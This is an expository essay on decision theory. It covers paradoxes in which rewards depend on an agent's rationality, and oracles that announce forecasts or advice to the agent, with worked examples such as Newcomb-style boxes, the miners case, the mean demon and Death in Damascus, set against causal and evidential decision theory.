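Robert Koons (1992), in the introduction to *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*, adapts the puzzle to make the contradiction more direct. Rowena lets Columna take either box A, which is empty, or box B, which contains $100. She promises a further $1,000 if Columna chooses irrationally. Rowena and Columna are ideal reasoners, Rowena always keeps her promises, and all of this is common knowledge between them (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on).

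If taking A would be irrational, it would bring Columna $1,000, which is $900 more than B, so taking it would be rational. If taking A would not be irrational, it would bring her nothing, which is at least $100 less than B, so taking it would be irrational. Taking A is therefore irrational if and only if it is not irrational.

Gaifman concludes that Mr Z.'s promise is useless to Adam, while Koons blames our principles of rationality. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a theory is inconsistent if it implies every instance of the schema "'S' is true if and only if S", even though each instance looks harmless. Koons argued in his dissertation, *Analogues of the Liar Paradox in Systems of Epistemic Logic* (1987), that some very plausible principles of rationality, which game theorists take for granted, are inconsistent in the same way when we state them naively.

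Later in the book, Koons develops a context-sensitive solution to the Liar and its relatives. On this kind of approach, a word such as "true" or "irrational" may apply to different things in different contexts. Rowena could then call a choice irrational afterwards in a different sense from the one Columna used while deliberating. This may remove the contradiction, but Columna still has to pick a box, and she can't do so confidently until she knows which sense Rowena meant.

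### Reasons that refer to the choice

Gaifman's second puzzle, the Rational Man, contains no contradiction. The boxes are the same, but Mr Z. promises Adam $100 if he acts *rationally*. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it, for a total of $120. The bonus gives him no extra reason to take both boxes.

To see this, suppose the second box is harder to open, and Adam would have to pay someone $11 to crack it. The box holds only $10, so he should leave it alone, keep the first $10 and collect the bonus for being sensible. If he pays, he is left with $9 and gets no bonus.

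But suppose Adam starts by assuming that paying is rational. He then expects $9 + $100 = $109 from paying and $10 from not paying, which seems to confirm his assumption. If he instead assumes that paying is *not* rational, he expects $9 from paying and $110 from not paying, which seems to confirm that assumption just as well. The sentence "This sentence is true" has the same defect, because we can call it true or false without contradiction and nothing determines which it is. Only the comparison of $10 with $11 gives Adam a reason that doesn't depend on already assuming which act is rational.

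Gaifman draws a general rule, the **acyclicity principle**, from the two puzzles. An agent's reasons for choosing an act may refer to the act but not, directly or indirectly, to the choosing of it. He allows one exception, for signals to other people. If I meet a friend at the airport mainly to show her that I chose to come, my reason refers to my choosing, but it does so through what she will believe.

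The rule blocks the argument that got Adam into trouble. He has a good reason to take both boxes: $20 is more than $10. The argument against taking both is that *if he does so for that reason*, he will have chosen rationally and lost a bonus he could have had. This argument refers to his own choosing, so Adam must disregard it. Gaifman also applies the rule to forecasts of the agent's own choice, such as a prophet's forecast that nobody will heed her warning.

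He thinks the rule does more than avoid paradox. I can try to help someone, and I may do it for the right reasons, but I can't *try* to have the right reasons. Suppose Mr Z. offers me $100 for choosing to do something, rather than for doing it. I will do it as conspicuously as I can, so that he believes I chose it. If he clamps a device on my head that detects my real intentions, I don't know how to give him what he is asking for.

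Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle involves a reward of this kind. Someone will pay me to *intend* to drink a toxin tomorrow, whether or not I then drink it. As *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) explains, Kavka argues that I can't form this intention, and so can't win the money, even though forming it seems easy for a large enough sum.

The principle restricts only Adam's reasons for the choice in front of him, so telling him to disregard a true promise of $100 is less perverse than it may seem. Gaifman lets an agent refer freely to his *future* choices. If Adam hears of the offer the night before, he may sensibly take a pill that will make him choose on a whim in the morning. He may also try to fool a less perceptive Mr Z. If Mr Z. has kept the bonus secret and Adam hears of it from someone else, Adam can take one box in order to *look* irrational, which counts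 as a signal. This wouldn't work on a Mr Z. who knows everything.

The principle is less helpful with Newcomb's problem. Gaifman thinks that if the player's choice has no bearing on what is in the opaque box, it would be circular to treat the choice as evidence about the contents, and the player should take both boxes. But he thinks a player who has watched one-boxers get rich in enough rounds should accept that the choice does have a bearing on the contents, even though it doesn't cause them. He would then take one box, and he suspects that Lewis would soon do the same. A two-boxer could accept the acyclicity principle but deny that the choice has this bearing.

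### An inconsistent story, or no rational choice

Some people have told Gaifman that his story is inconsistent. They say the bonus would be Adam's best result, so Mr Z. has promised that Adam will get the most money if and only if he acts so as not to get the most money. This would be like a game that a player wins if and only if he tries not to win.

Gaifman replies that this follows only if a rational Adam can get the bonus, and he can't. The most he can get by reasoning is $20, by taking both boxes. Nothing in the story is impossible. Mr Z. makes a promise, Adam acts, and Mr Z. pays or not depending on what Adam believed when he acted.

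The charge has more force against Koons and Lewis, who stipulate more. If an ideal reasoner always finds the rational choice, and Columna's problem has no rational choice, then the problem can't contain an ideal reasoner. Lewis himself says that his story is impossible. A predictor could announce that she will pay for choices that are irrational according to EDT, but she couldn't carry out this policy with a player who believed her, followed her reasoning and knew how accurate she was.

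Another response is that Adam's situation leaves him no rational choice. Most of the debate over whether such dilemmas are possible has been in ethics. *Two types of moral dilemmas* (Vallentyne 1989) distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which an agent has a duty to do each of several incompatible things, from prohibition dilemmas, in which everything she can do is wrong. Vallentyne thinks the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas. Robin Cubitt uses the term "feasibility dilemma" for a similar problem about rationality, in which an agent can't satisfy all of its requirements. He shows that such dilemmas are possible on some conceptions of rationality but not on others. *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas* (Christensen 2021) mentions Newcomb's problem, which Graham Priest has discussed, among the cases in this literature.

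Adam will regret either choice, which suggests that he is in a prohibition dilemma. But if both of his acts are irrational, both earn the bonus. As the last row of the table shows, he then gets $120 for taking both boxes and $110 for taking one, so taking both isn't irrational. The same reasoning applies to Columna, who would get $1,100 from B and $1,000 from A.

A defender of the dilemma could say instead that Adam's choice is neither rational nor irrational. In that case, shown in the third row of the table, no bonus is payable and $20 is clearly better than $10. To hold this position, the defender must tell Adam not to infer anything about the bonus from that comparison. Gaifman proposes the same restriction, and it leaves Adam with a rational choice. His principle is the best of the three responses to the Irrational Man because it explains why a sensible person would take the $20.

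### Paying before the act and after it

Mr Z.'s bonus is a problem for CDT because he decides whether to pay it after Adam acts. Adam's choice therefore causally affects whether Adam gets the bonus, and a causal decision theorist has to include this among the effects of each act. The sums in the table are the same for CDT and EDT.

Suppose instead that a predictor pays the $100 into Adam's bank account the day before, if and only if she foresees that he will choose irrationally. Let *p* be Adam's probability that the money is already there. For CDT, taking one box is worth $10 + $100 × *p* and taking both is worth $20 + $100 × *p*. Taking both is better by $10 whatever *p* is, so taking one box is irrational, and the predictor pays Adam if she expects him to take one box. This version is a small Newcomb problem, without the loop.

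EDT does not avoid the problem this way. It favours one-boxing if the probability of the bonus given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.1. So a good predictor who pays for choices that are irrational according to EDT produces Lewis's contradiction again.

But early payment doesn't always protect CDT. In another game in Gallow's dialogue, the players must open a black door or a white one. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind whichever door she expects them not to open. If Chloe becomes sure that she will open the black door, she should think the money is probably behind the white one. White is then worth $80 to her and black $20. If she changes her mind, the values swap. The philosopher William Harper said that there is no rational choice in such cases. Other causal decision theorists let the agent go back and forth until she thinks she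 is equally likely to open either door. Both doors then look equally good, and she may open either.

CDT's advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem is stable because taking both is better wherever the money is. Neither option has that advantage in a case Roy Sorensen adapted from an idea of Brian Skyrms, quoted in Futility Closet's *Rational Self-Denial* (2010). An agent may take box A or box B, and a predictor of the right act has put a prize in whichever box it would be irrational to take. Someone adds a small bonus for taking B. If this makes B the only rational choice, the prize must be in A, and the agent should take A instead.

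This argument is harder to ignore when the bonus is large. Sorensen considers a bonus of $900, nearly as large as the prize, and giving up a sure $900 seems irrational. Suppose the prize is $1,000. If B is the only rational choice, the prize is in A, so A pays $1,000 and B pays $900. If A is the only rational choice, the prize is in B, so B pays $1,900 and A pays nothing. Neither box can therefore be the only rational choice, even though the prize was in its box before the agent began to think. A bonus of $1,100 would remove the difficulty, because B would then pay more wherever the prize is.

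## Telling an agent what it will do

Newcomb's predictor never tells the player her forecast. If she did, his response might make the forecast false.

Suppose Ada walks into a café that serves only tea and coffee, and an oracle tells her which she will order. We can describe Ada by a function *f* that maps each announcement to the drink she then orders. "You will order tea" is true if and only if *f*(tea) = tea. An announcement that leads to the act it names is a **fixed point** of *f*. Only fixed points are stable, meaning still true after Ada has heard them and responded. With two drinks, there are four possible functions.

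| Ada's habit | Told "tea", she orders | Told "coffee", she orders | True announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always orders tea | Tea | Tea | "Tea" |
| Always orders coffee | Coffee | Coffee | "Coffee" |
| Does what she hears she will do | Tea | Coffee | Either |
| Does the opposite | Coffee | Tea | None |

In the third row, any drink the oracle announces will be right, but the oracle is choosing Ada's drink rather than foreseeing it. In the fourth row, any drink it announces to her will be wrong, even though it knows exactly what she will order after each announcement and could tell the waiter without her hearing. With more options, every announcement can be wrong even if the agent isn't contrary. Ada might order coffee when told "tea", water when told "coffee", and tea when told "water".

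The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, called a statement that is falsified by its own utterance a pragmatic paradox. The encyclopedia also gives an example of the reverse, a forecast that comes true because it was announced. A weatherman warns that a midnight tsunami will kill people along the shore. Instead of keeping people away, the warning draws sightseers who want to watch the wave, and some of them drown.

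### Announcing a probability

An oracle that cannot correctly name what an agent will do may still be able to announce a correct probability. Suppose that if it tells Ada there is a chance *p* that she will order tea, the actual chance becomes 0.9 − 0.6*p*. The more confidently it forecasts tea, the less she wants it. The announcement is true if *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5625.

A forecaster who tried to reach this figure by correcting her mistakes would need many corrections. Announcing 0.9 would lower the chance to 0.36, announcing 0.36 would raise it to 0.684, and announcing 0.684 would lower it to about 0.49. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) recall in *Reflexive Prediction* that this regress of corrections first led people to think that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences. But the forecaster can solve the equation before she announces anything.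 In Ada's case the corrections happen to converge on 0.5625. If Ada's response were 1 − *p* instead, they would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, but 0.5 would still be a true announcement.

Herbert Simon (1954) proved that a forecaster can announce a true election forecast even when voters read it before they vote. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved the same for a wider range of social events. The proof is easy when the forecast is a single probability. If the oracle announces 0, the actual chance is at least 0, and if it announces 1, the actual chance is at most 1. So if the actual chance changes continuously with the announcement, the two must be equal at some point between 0 and 1, inclusive. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers use, extends this to several bounded quantities, such as the vote shares of five parties.

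"Smoothly" here means continuously, without jumps. Suppose Ada orders tea whenever the announced chance of tea is below 0.5, and coffee otherwise. The actual chance of tea is then 1 if the announced chance is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the two are never equal. The same difficulty affects anyone whose response to each announcement is certain, because her chance of ordering tea is always 0 or 1 and can't change from one to the other without a jump. Announcing a probability therefore helps with a contrarian only if her response involves some real chance.

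Forecasting a crowd's behaviour also helps, because a thousand people with slightly different thresholds together respond almost continuously. The theorem is still an idealisation, since 0.5625 of a thousand customers is 562.5, and the actual number of customers must be whole.

Later work disagrees about how much the theorem guarantees. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) claims that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them. It uses a different standard of accuracy, which requires the forecasts to pass a chosen set of statistical tests. A weaker standard can be easier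 to meet. For example, if a forecaster tells the Ada with the sharp threshold "0.49" and "0.51" on alternate days, she orders tea on half of the days. The forecasts average 0.5, so they are right on average, even though each one misses the actual chance by 0.51.

### Predictor and Avoider

Michael Scriven argued in 1964 that a determined agent could defeat a forecast without being told it, unlike a contrarian who has to hear the forecast first. He wanted to refute predictive determinism, the thesis that every event is foreseeable. In his example, Predictor has all the data, laws and computing power needed to predict other people's choices, and Avoider wants above all not to be predicted. Predictor keeps his forecast secret, but Avoider has the same data, laws and computing power, so he works out the forecast himself and does something else.

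David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both Predictor and Avoider could finish their calculations. How much computing each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose Avoider needs at least one step more than Predictor, so that he can copy the forecast and then reverse it. Suppose also that Predictor needs at least one step more than Avoider, so that he can follow him to the end. If Predictor has 1,000 steps, Avoider needs 1,001, but then Predictor needs 1,002. For any given avoider, there could be a predictor powerful enough to finish, and vice versa, but it doesn't follow that there could be a pair who both finish against each other.

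This seems to me a complete answer to Scriven where the forecast is secret, but it is no help to an oracle that speaks.

Once the oracle has announced its forecast, Avoider doesn't need to calculate anything. A lamp wired to turn on when somebody types "off", and to stay dark when somebody types "on", would defeat the oracle just as well. Philosophers call this the **paradox of predictability**. A system can obey deterministic laws and an onlooker can predict it perfectly, even though nobody can truthfully tell it what it will do. The lamp doesn't threaten determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Scriven's argument didn't either, because the past might fix everything that happens without anyone being able to foresee it all.

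### The Yankees and the Red Sox

An oracle may also forecast an act's outcome without naming the act. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) describes Mary, who must bet on one of two baseball teams, the Yankees or the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the games between them.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

Without an oracle, betting on the Yankees is clearly better. It is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70 on average, while betting on the Red Sox is worth 0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $2 = −$0.70.

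Now suppose that before each bet, a perfect predictor of both Mary's choices and the games tells her whether she will win her bet. If she hears that she will win, the Yankees bet pays $1 and the Red Sox bet pays $2. If she hears that she will lose, the Yankees bet costs her $2 and the Red Sox bet costs her $1. Mary follows EDT, so she bets on the Red Sox either way. Because the Yankees still win 90% of the games, she loses an average of $0.70 a bet, which is much worse than she would have done without hearing the predictions.

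Someone could make the same mistake without the oracle by reasoning that he will either win or lose his bet, and that the Red Sox bet is better in both cases. Like the student who decided not to study, he overlooks that his choice affects which case he ends up in. Arntzenius imagines a population in which half the people always bet on the Yankees and half always bet on the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the time for both groups, so the Yankees bettors win 90% of their bets and the Red Sox bettors win only 10%. The oracle makes the bad argument tempting again by telling Mary whether she will win or lose her bet.

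Arntzenius uses the example against the argument that one-boxers must be rational because they end up rich. A causal decision theorist who considers whether the Yankees will win, rather than whether he will win his bet, keeps betting on them and earns an average of $0.70 per bet. In this example, causal decision theorists are the ones who predictably get richer.

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, answers that "predictably" must mean predictably on the agent's own evidence. Once Mary has heard that she will win, her evidence favours the $2 bet. Schwarz, reviewing Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, objects that this reading judges each choice by its expected payoff given the act, as EDT does. An argument from riches that needs this premise therefore assumes EDT's standard and can't support EDT. Schwarz prefers to compare people for whom everything outside their control is the same,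 but he admits that he can't justify this comparison without begging the question either.

The causal bettor succeeds only if he has no opinion about which bet he will place, a condition Arntzenius puts in a footnote. If he thinks the two bets equally likely, neither announcement changes his 90% confidence that the Yankees will win. But if he hears "you will lose" and is sure that he will bet on the Yankees, he must conclude that the Red Sox will win, so he should switch. Once he is sure that he will bet on the Red Sox, he must conclude that the Yankees will win, so he should switch back. If he hears "you will win" instead, whichever bet he expects to place looks like the right one.

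Joe Carlsmith has argued that this kind of instability makes the example a doubtful objection to EDT. But Mary's ranking of the bets is stable. She asks what each bet would pay given that she places it and the oracle is right, and the answer doesn't depend on how likely she is to place it, provided she isn't already certain what she will do. A bettor following CDT, by contrast, would keep changing her mind.

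### Which worlds must the forecast fit?

In *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, a LessWrong reply to Carlsmith, Leong finds a different fault in Mary's reasoning. Suppose the oracle knows that the Yankees will win, and that Mary will bet on them if she hears that she will win. It can then safely tell her that she will win, because its forecast has to be true only in the world that actually occurs, not in one where she bets on the Red Sox. If she were going to respond by betting on the Red Sox, the oracle wouldn't have told her she would win. She therefore can't infer from "you will win" that a bet on the Red Sox would win.

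To see what the oracle can truthfully say, we can list every way of responding to it.

| Bet after "you will win" | Bet after "you will lose" | True if the Yankees win | True if the Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | Yankees | "You will win" | "You will lose" |
| Red Sox | Red Sox | "You will lose" | "You will win" |
| Yankees | Red Sox | Either | Neither |
| Red Sox | Yankees | Neither | Either |

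Leong describes the case in the last row where the Yankees win, and concludes that the oracle could avoid a mistake there only by making no prediction. In Mary's case, which is in the second row, the oracle can always make exactly one true prediction, and nine times out of ten it is that she will lose.

Leong thinks the point counts against CDT as well as EDT, because both assume the oracle's prediction will hold whatever the agent does. That is true of Mary, but not of Arntzenius's causal bettor, who holds the result of the *game* fixed and lets the truth of the announcement vary with his bet.

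In the comments, Vladimir Nesov suggested amending this so that the forecast has to be true only in the world where the oracle *delivers* it, which may not be the actual world. Suppose the oracle unavoidably takes 100 units of utility from the agent after each prediction. Her best strategy is to be someone who would falsify anything it said. The oracle then can't deliver a correct prediction, so her plan for responding to predictions keeps it from speaking and taking the utility.

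Leong adopted the amendment, but Nesov then decided that it had lost something. We can imagine many worlds where the oracle delivers a given prediction, one for each thing the agent might do next. The prediction has to be true only in the world where she does what she really would do after hearing it.

Another commenter thought the principle unnecessary. If something says "you will win", and this leads you to bet on the Red Sox and lose, then it said something false in the actual world and isn't an oracle. A real oracle would stay silent whenever any answer would make itself false. This is a good objection to a story in which the oracle must announce a result to every bettor, which the last two rows of the table show it can't do. But allowing silence doesn't help Mary, because the oracle never needs to be silent with her. It is also consistent with Leong's principle, since an oracle that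 speaks only when it can speak truly is still speaking about one world.

Silence can even be informative. A bettor in the third row knows that the oracle is silent only when the Red Sox are going to win, so she can respond to silence by betting on them. Her average return then depends on which of two truthful policies the oracle follows. If it says "you will win" whenever it can, she averages 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $2 = $1.10 a bet, which is more than anyone could make by ignoring it. If it says "you will lose" whenever it can, she averages 0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $2 = −$0.70.

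Leong's principle leaves it unclear how the agent should use the forecast when comparing her options, because she doesn't know in advance which world will be actual. Nesov tentatively suggests that she suppose the forecast is correct under each option, just as she supposes that she takes each option although she will take only one. (How to suppose an act already ruled out is a separate problem.) But this is what Mary does, and it leads her to choose the Red Sox again.

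Whether that is a mistake depends on what makes the forecast true. One commenter replaces the oracle with somebody who promises to fix the game so that Mary wins her bet, or so that she loses it. She should then bet on the Red Sox, because the result will depend on her bet. In Arntzenius's story nobody fixes the game, so to suppose that she would still win after switching teams is to suppose that the switch would change the score. A causal decision theorist finds this argument conclusive, but a defender of EDT will say that it begs the question, as it does in Newcomb's problem.

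### Knowing how things will turn out

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), defines **foreknowledge** as knowledge that is at least partly about the future and is caused by the future events themselves. A time traveller's report would qualify, but a forecast by Newcomb's predictor wouldn't, since she presumably works from facts about the player's past. Lewis thought foreknowledge was much more troublesome for decision theory than Newcomb's problem, but Gallow argues that it creates no new problems for CDT.

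One of Gallow's cases has the same structure as the baseball bets. Santa has left a toy for either you or your sister and coal for the other. You have a sticker to put on one of the wrapped gifts, and an oracle tells you that the gift you choose contains the toy. Christopher Hitchcock's decision theory requires you to put the sticker on your own gift. Gallow thinks you have no reason to prefer either gift, because the sticker doesn't change what is inside. If your sister paid $90 to put the sticker on her gift, someone who could see through the wrapping would know that she had wasted her money, whichever gift held the toy.

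A forecast is much easier to use when it is about something the act doesn't affect. If an oracle says that your taxi will arrive in one minute, it makes sense to get your coat. Gallow gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that costs $50 and pays out $150 on heads. Based on the odds alone, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25. But an oracle has told you that the coin will land tails, and betting won't affect how it lands, so you would lose $50. CDT gives the wrong answer if it uses the 50% chance. Gallow avoids this by holding fixed everything that is causally independent of the choice, including how the coin lands.

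He then changes the case so that your act does affect the outcome being forecast. You must flip either a black coin, which has a 2/3 chance of heads, or a white one, which has a 2/3 chance of tails. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you win and lose nothing. The oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. It seems obvious that you should flip the white one.

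Gallow thinks this is too quick. If you flip white, the oracle was talking about the white coin, and you have learned nothing about how the black one would have landed, so flipping black would have had an expected value of 2/3 × $90 − 1/3 × $90 = $30. If you flip black, you lose $90 and should have flipped white. CDT's advice therefore depends on what you expect to do. It recommends white if you think you are more than 25% likely to flip black, and black if you think you are less likely than that. Gallow regards this dependence as a real defect in CDT, but an old one, since it also arises with predictors who have no foreknowledge.

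He thinks the temptation comes from confusing "the coin will land tails" with "the coin will land tails whatever I do". The same confusion can be dangerous. Suppose smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, hardly anything else blackens them, and an oracle tells you that yours will blacken. Reuben Stern has argued in a similar case that you should smoke, since you already know the damage is coming. Gallow replies that if you smoke, smoking will be the cause of the damage, and you would have been fine without it. If you found yourself refusing the cigarettes, that would be evidence that the oracle was wrong or that you had misheard it.

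An old argument against free will contains a similar mistake. If I know that you will finish reading an article tomorrow, then you will finish it, and so, supposedly, you will finish it even if you resolve not to. The last step doesn't follow, because if you were going to stop halfway, I wouldn't have known that you would finish.

In Gallow's simplest case, you choose between $1 and $100 after an oracle tells you that you will take the $1. He says you should still take the $100, because the announcement hasn't changed what either option pays. If you take the $1 and say it was inevitable, you are confusing what was known with what was inevitable. You could have reached for the $100 and grown more confident as you did so that the oracle was mistaken. The oracle can truthfully make this forecast only to someone who would still take the $1 after hearing it.

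## Telling an agent what it should do

Ada can make "You will order tea" false by ordering coffee, but that wouldn't make "You *should* order tea" false, because ignoring good advice doesn't make it bad. However, when an oracle announces what an agent should do, it changes what she knows, so the advice may be right until she hears it and wrong afterwards.

### The miners

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a case that Derek Parfit took from Donald Regan. Ten miners are stuck together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuer doesn't know which. Floodwater is coming. She has enough sandbags to block one shaft, but blocking it would send all the water into the other. If she blocks neither, both shafts half fill and only the lowest miner drowns. The table gives the number of survivors.

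| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves five of them on average, and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuer therefore subjectively ought to block neither, although she knows this is not objectively best. Jill was in the same position with her three drugs.

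Suppose an oracle tells the rescuer, "Blocking shaft A is best", meaning objectively best. This reveals that the miners are in A, so she now ought to block A. The oracle revealed Jill's missing fact in the same way when it named her drug.

Suppose the oracle instead tells her, "On your evidence, you ought to block neither." This is true wherever the miners are, so it gives her no evidence about which shaft they are in. A rescuer who has already worked out that she should block neither learns nothing from it, while one who was about to block a shaft learns only that she has made a mistake.

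The rescuer should act on a fallible adviser's word only if he is very reliable. Blocking neither shaft saves nine of the ten miners, so blocking shaft A saves more on average only if the probability that the miners are there is above 0.9. If an adviser who is right 80% of the time names shaft A, blocking it saves eight miners on average, and she should still block neither.

"Block neither" doesn't reveal where the miners are, although an argument seems to show that it does. If the miners are in A, the rescuer ought to block A. She ought to block neither shaft, so the miners are not in A. The same argument would show that they are not in B. Kolodny and MacFarlane, who give the argument for shaft A, point out that we can't locate the miners by reflecting on our moral predicament. An obvious diagnosis is that "ought" is objective in the first premise and subjective in the second.

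Kolodny and MacFarlane revise the logic instead. On their account, "if the miners are in A" adds a supposition to the information we use to judge the rest of the sentence. The rescuer ought to block A relative to that larger body of information, but she ought to block neither shaft relative to what she actually knows. Both claims are true, so for sentences like these we can't always infer "not P" from "if P, then Q" and "not Q". They also have to give up the general validity of *modus ponens*, the inference from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", but that inference remains safe when P is already known. A rescuer who learns from the oracle that the miners are in A may conclude that she ought to block A.

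### Which "ought" does an adviser use?

Their case against the simpler diagnosis rests on how people give advice. The rescuer says she ought to leave both shafts open. A man who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If his "ought" is subjective and refers to her present evidence, his reply is false. If it is objective, his reply is true but doesn't contradict her, so he has no reason to say "No".

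A defender of the subjective reading can reply that the advice becomes true when the rescuer hears it, because it gives her the evidence she lacked. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that she and her adviser would then be talking about different bodies of evidence, so they still wouldn't disagree. The reply also works only if she trusts him. If she suspects that he wants the miners dead, his words don't give her that evidence, and if he knows she suspects this, then on this reading he is giving advice he knows to be false. Even before he spoke, he was also right to *believe* that she ought to block A, which the reply doesn't explain. The objection about trust doesn't apply to an oracle that the agent fully believes, but the other two do.

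The objective reading fails for an adviser who knows more than the rescuer but not everything. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine an adviser who understands hydrology but doesn't know where the miners are. He can see that if both shafts stay open, the first rush of water into A will bring down a clay wall, sealing A and flooding B. If the rescuer blocks A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide between the shafts. If she blocks B, all the water will go into A.

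| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 9 | 9 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 10 | 0 |

He tells her to block A, which guarantees nine survivors. This is the best option on his evidence but not on hers, since as far as she knows, leaving both shafts open guarantees nine. It isn't objectively best either, because one of the other options would save all ten. If every such case requires another sense of "ought", we end up with what Frank Jackson called an "annoying profusion of oughts".

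"Ought" may have a single meaning but refer to the speaker's evidence, as "here" refers to the speaker's location. The adviser then doesn't contradict the rescuer, just as someone in Anchorage who denies that it is warm "here" doesn't contradict someone in Miami who says it is. We could widen the relevant evidence to include anything that anyone might contribute, including physicists in a neighbouring shaft who happen to have heard the miners. But then the rescuer could hardly ever say what she ought to do. Kolodny and MacFarlane prefer a relativist view, in which the truth of an "ought" claim depends on the information of whoever is assessing it. After hearing the adviser, the rescuer can call her earlier claim false, even though it was reasonable when she made it.

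Kiesewetter, in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, accepts that it may be useful to speak of what someone ought to do relative to certain considerations. But he thinks a substantive dispute remains about the "overall ought", the one we use when we ask "What ought I to do?" An oracle that answers this question may need to consider the evidence the agent will have after hearing the answer.

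### When a recommendation stays right

A recommendation is **stable** if the recommended act is still subjectively right, according to some decision theory, for an agent who has heard the recommendation and expects to follow it. Both announcements to the rescuer are stable. A stable recommendation is the counterpart of a fixed point for forecasts, except that it must match what the agent ought to do rather than what she goes on to do.

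**Ratifiability** is a closely related concept in decision theory for choices made without an oracle. Richard Jeffrey introduced it as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions, according to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990). *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (Weirich, 1986) defines a ratifiable option as one that would have maximum expected utility if the agent took it.

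The mean demon, which Sorensen adapted from Skyrms, shows how a recommendation can fail this test. It is the earlier case of the prize and the bonus, except that in Sorensen's version, quoted by Futility Closet, the demon predicts what the agent will do. He has put $1,000 in whichever of boxes A and B he predicts she will leave behind, and she gets an extra $900 for taking B. Suppose he is right 99% of the time, whichever box people take.

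An oracle tells her that she ought to take B, and she expects to do so. She is then 99% sure that the demon foresaw this and put the $1,000 in A. CDT gives:

- Box A: 0.99 × $1,000 = $990.
- Box B: 0.01 × $1,000 + $900 = $910.

So she ought to take A. Suppose the oracle tells her to take A instead, and she expects to do that. The money is now probably in B:

- Box A: 0.01 × $1,000 = $10.
- Box B: 0.99 × $1,000 + $900 = $1,890.

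So she ought to take B. Under CDT, neither recommendation is stable.

Under EDT, taking A is worth $10 and taking B is worth $910 whichever choice she expects to make, so "Take B" is stable. As before, this assumes she isn't already certain of her choice.

The $900 version is a problem for CDT only if the demon predicts very accurately. If he is right with probability *r*, an agent who expects to take B values A at $1,000 × *r* and B at $1,000 × (1 − *r*) + $900, so A is better only if *r* is above 0.95. If he is right 90% of the time, B is worth $1,000 and A only $900, so CDT can recommend B without difficulty. Without the $900 bonus, both recommendations are unstable even if the demon is only slightly better than a coin toss.

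The mean demon also raises a problem for the semantics of "if". Under CDT, "If you are going to take B, you ought to take A" is true of his boxes. But Carr explains in *The If P, Ought P Problem* that the standard theory in linguistics makes every sentence of the form "if P, ought P" trivially true, including "If you are going to take B, you ought to take B." She argues that information affects an "ought" in two ways, and that theories such as Kolodny and MacFarlane's wrongly make the two vary together. Cases of "self-frustrating oughts" show that one can vary without the other.

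Suppose a friendly demon replaces the mean one and puts the $1,000 in the box he predicts the agent *will* take. The agent still gets a $900 bonus for taking B. If the oracle names A and the agent expects to take it, A is worth 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 and B is worth 0.01 × $1,000 + $900 = $910. If the oracle names B and the agent expects to take it, B is worth $1,890 and A is worth $10. Both recommendations are stable under CDT, so the oracle can recommend either box and be right. But an agent who follows "Take B" will usually leave with $1,900, while one who follows "Take A" will usually leave with $1,000.

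A stable recommendation can therefore be poor advice. EDT recommends only B, which it values at $1,890 against $990 for A. In Skyrms's original version, the Nice Demon, A yields 1 if the demon foresees it, B yields 2 if he foresees it, and an act he doesn't foresee yields nothing. Both options are ratifiable, but Weirich thinks only B is rational.

### When neither recommendation is stable

Gibbard and Harper gave the best-known example of this instability. Death has an appointment tomorrow with a man in Damascus, who can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death's appointment book lists a city based on very good predictions of where the man will be, and he dies if and only if he is in that city. Whichever city he leans towards, the other looks safer.

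Some causal decision theorists responded to the black and white doors by saying that the man should keep deliberating until he reaches a balance point, where both cities look equally good. Armendt (2019) favours this response in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*.

In the mean demon case with the $900 bonus, let *q* be the agent's probability that the demon predicted A and so put the money in B. Box A is worth $1,000 × (1 − *q*) and box B is worth $1,000 × *q* + $900. The two values are equal when *q* = 0.05.

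| Her chance of taking A | Chance he predicted A | Value of A | Value of B | She leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $500 | $1,400 | B |
| 10% | 10.8% | $892 | $1,008 | B |
| 2% | 3.0% | $970 | $930 | A |
| 4.1% | 5% | $950 | $950 | Neither |

At the balance point, an oracle can truthfully tell her that either box will do. She still has to pick one, and as soon as she is sure that she will pick B, A looks better by $80 again. The balance also costs money. If the demon's 99% record holds for people who pick in this way, they average about $873, while people who simply take B average $910. (A causal decision theorist will answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that this shows only whom the demon favours.)

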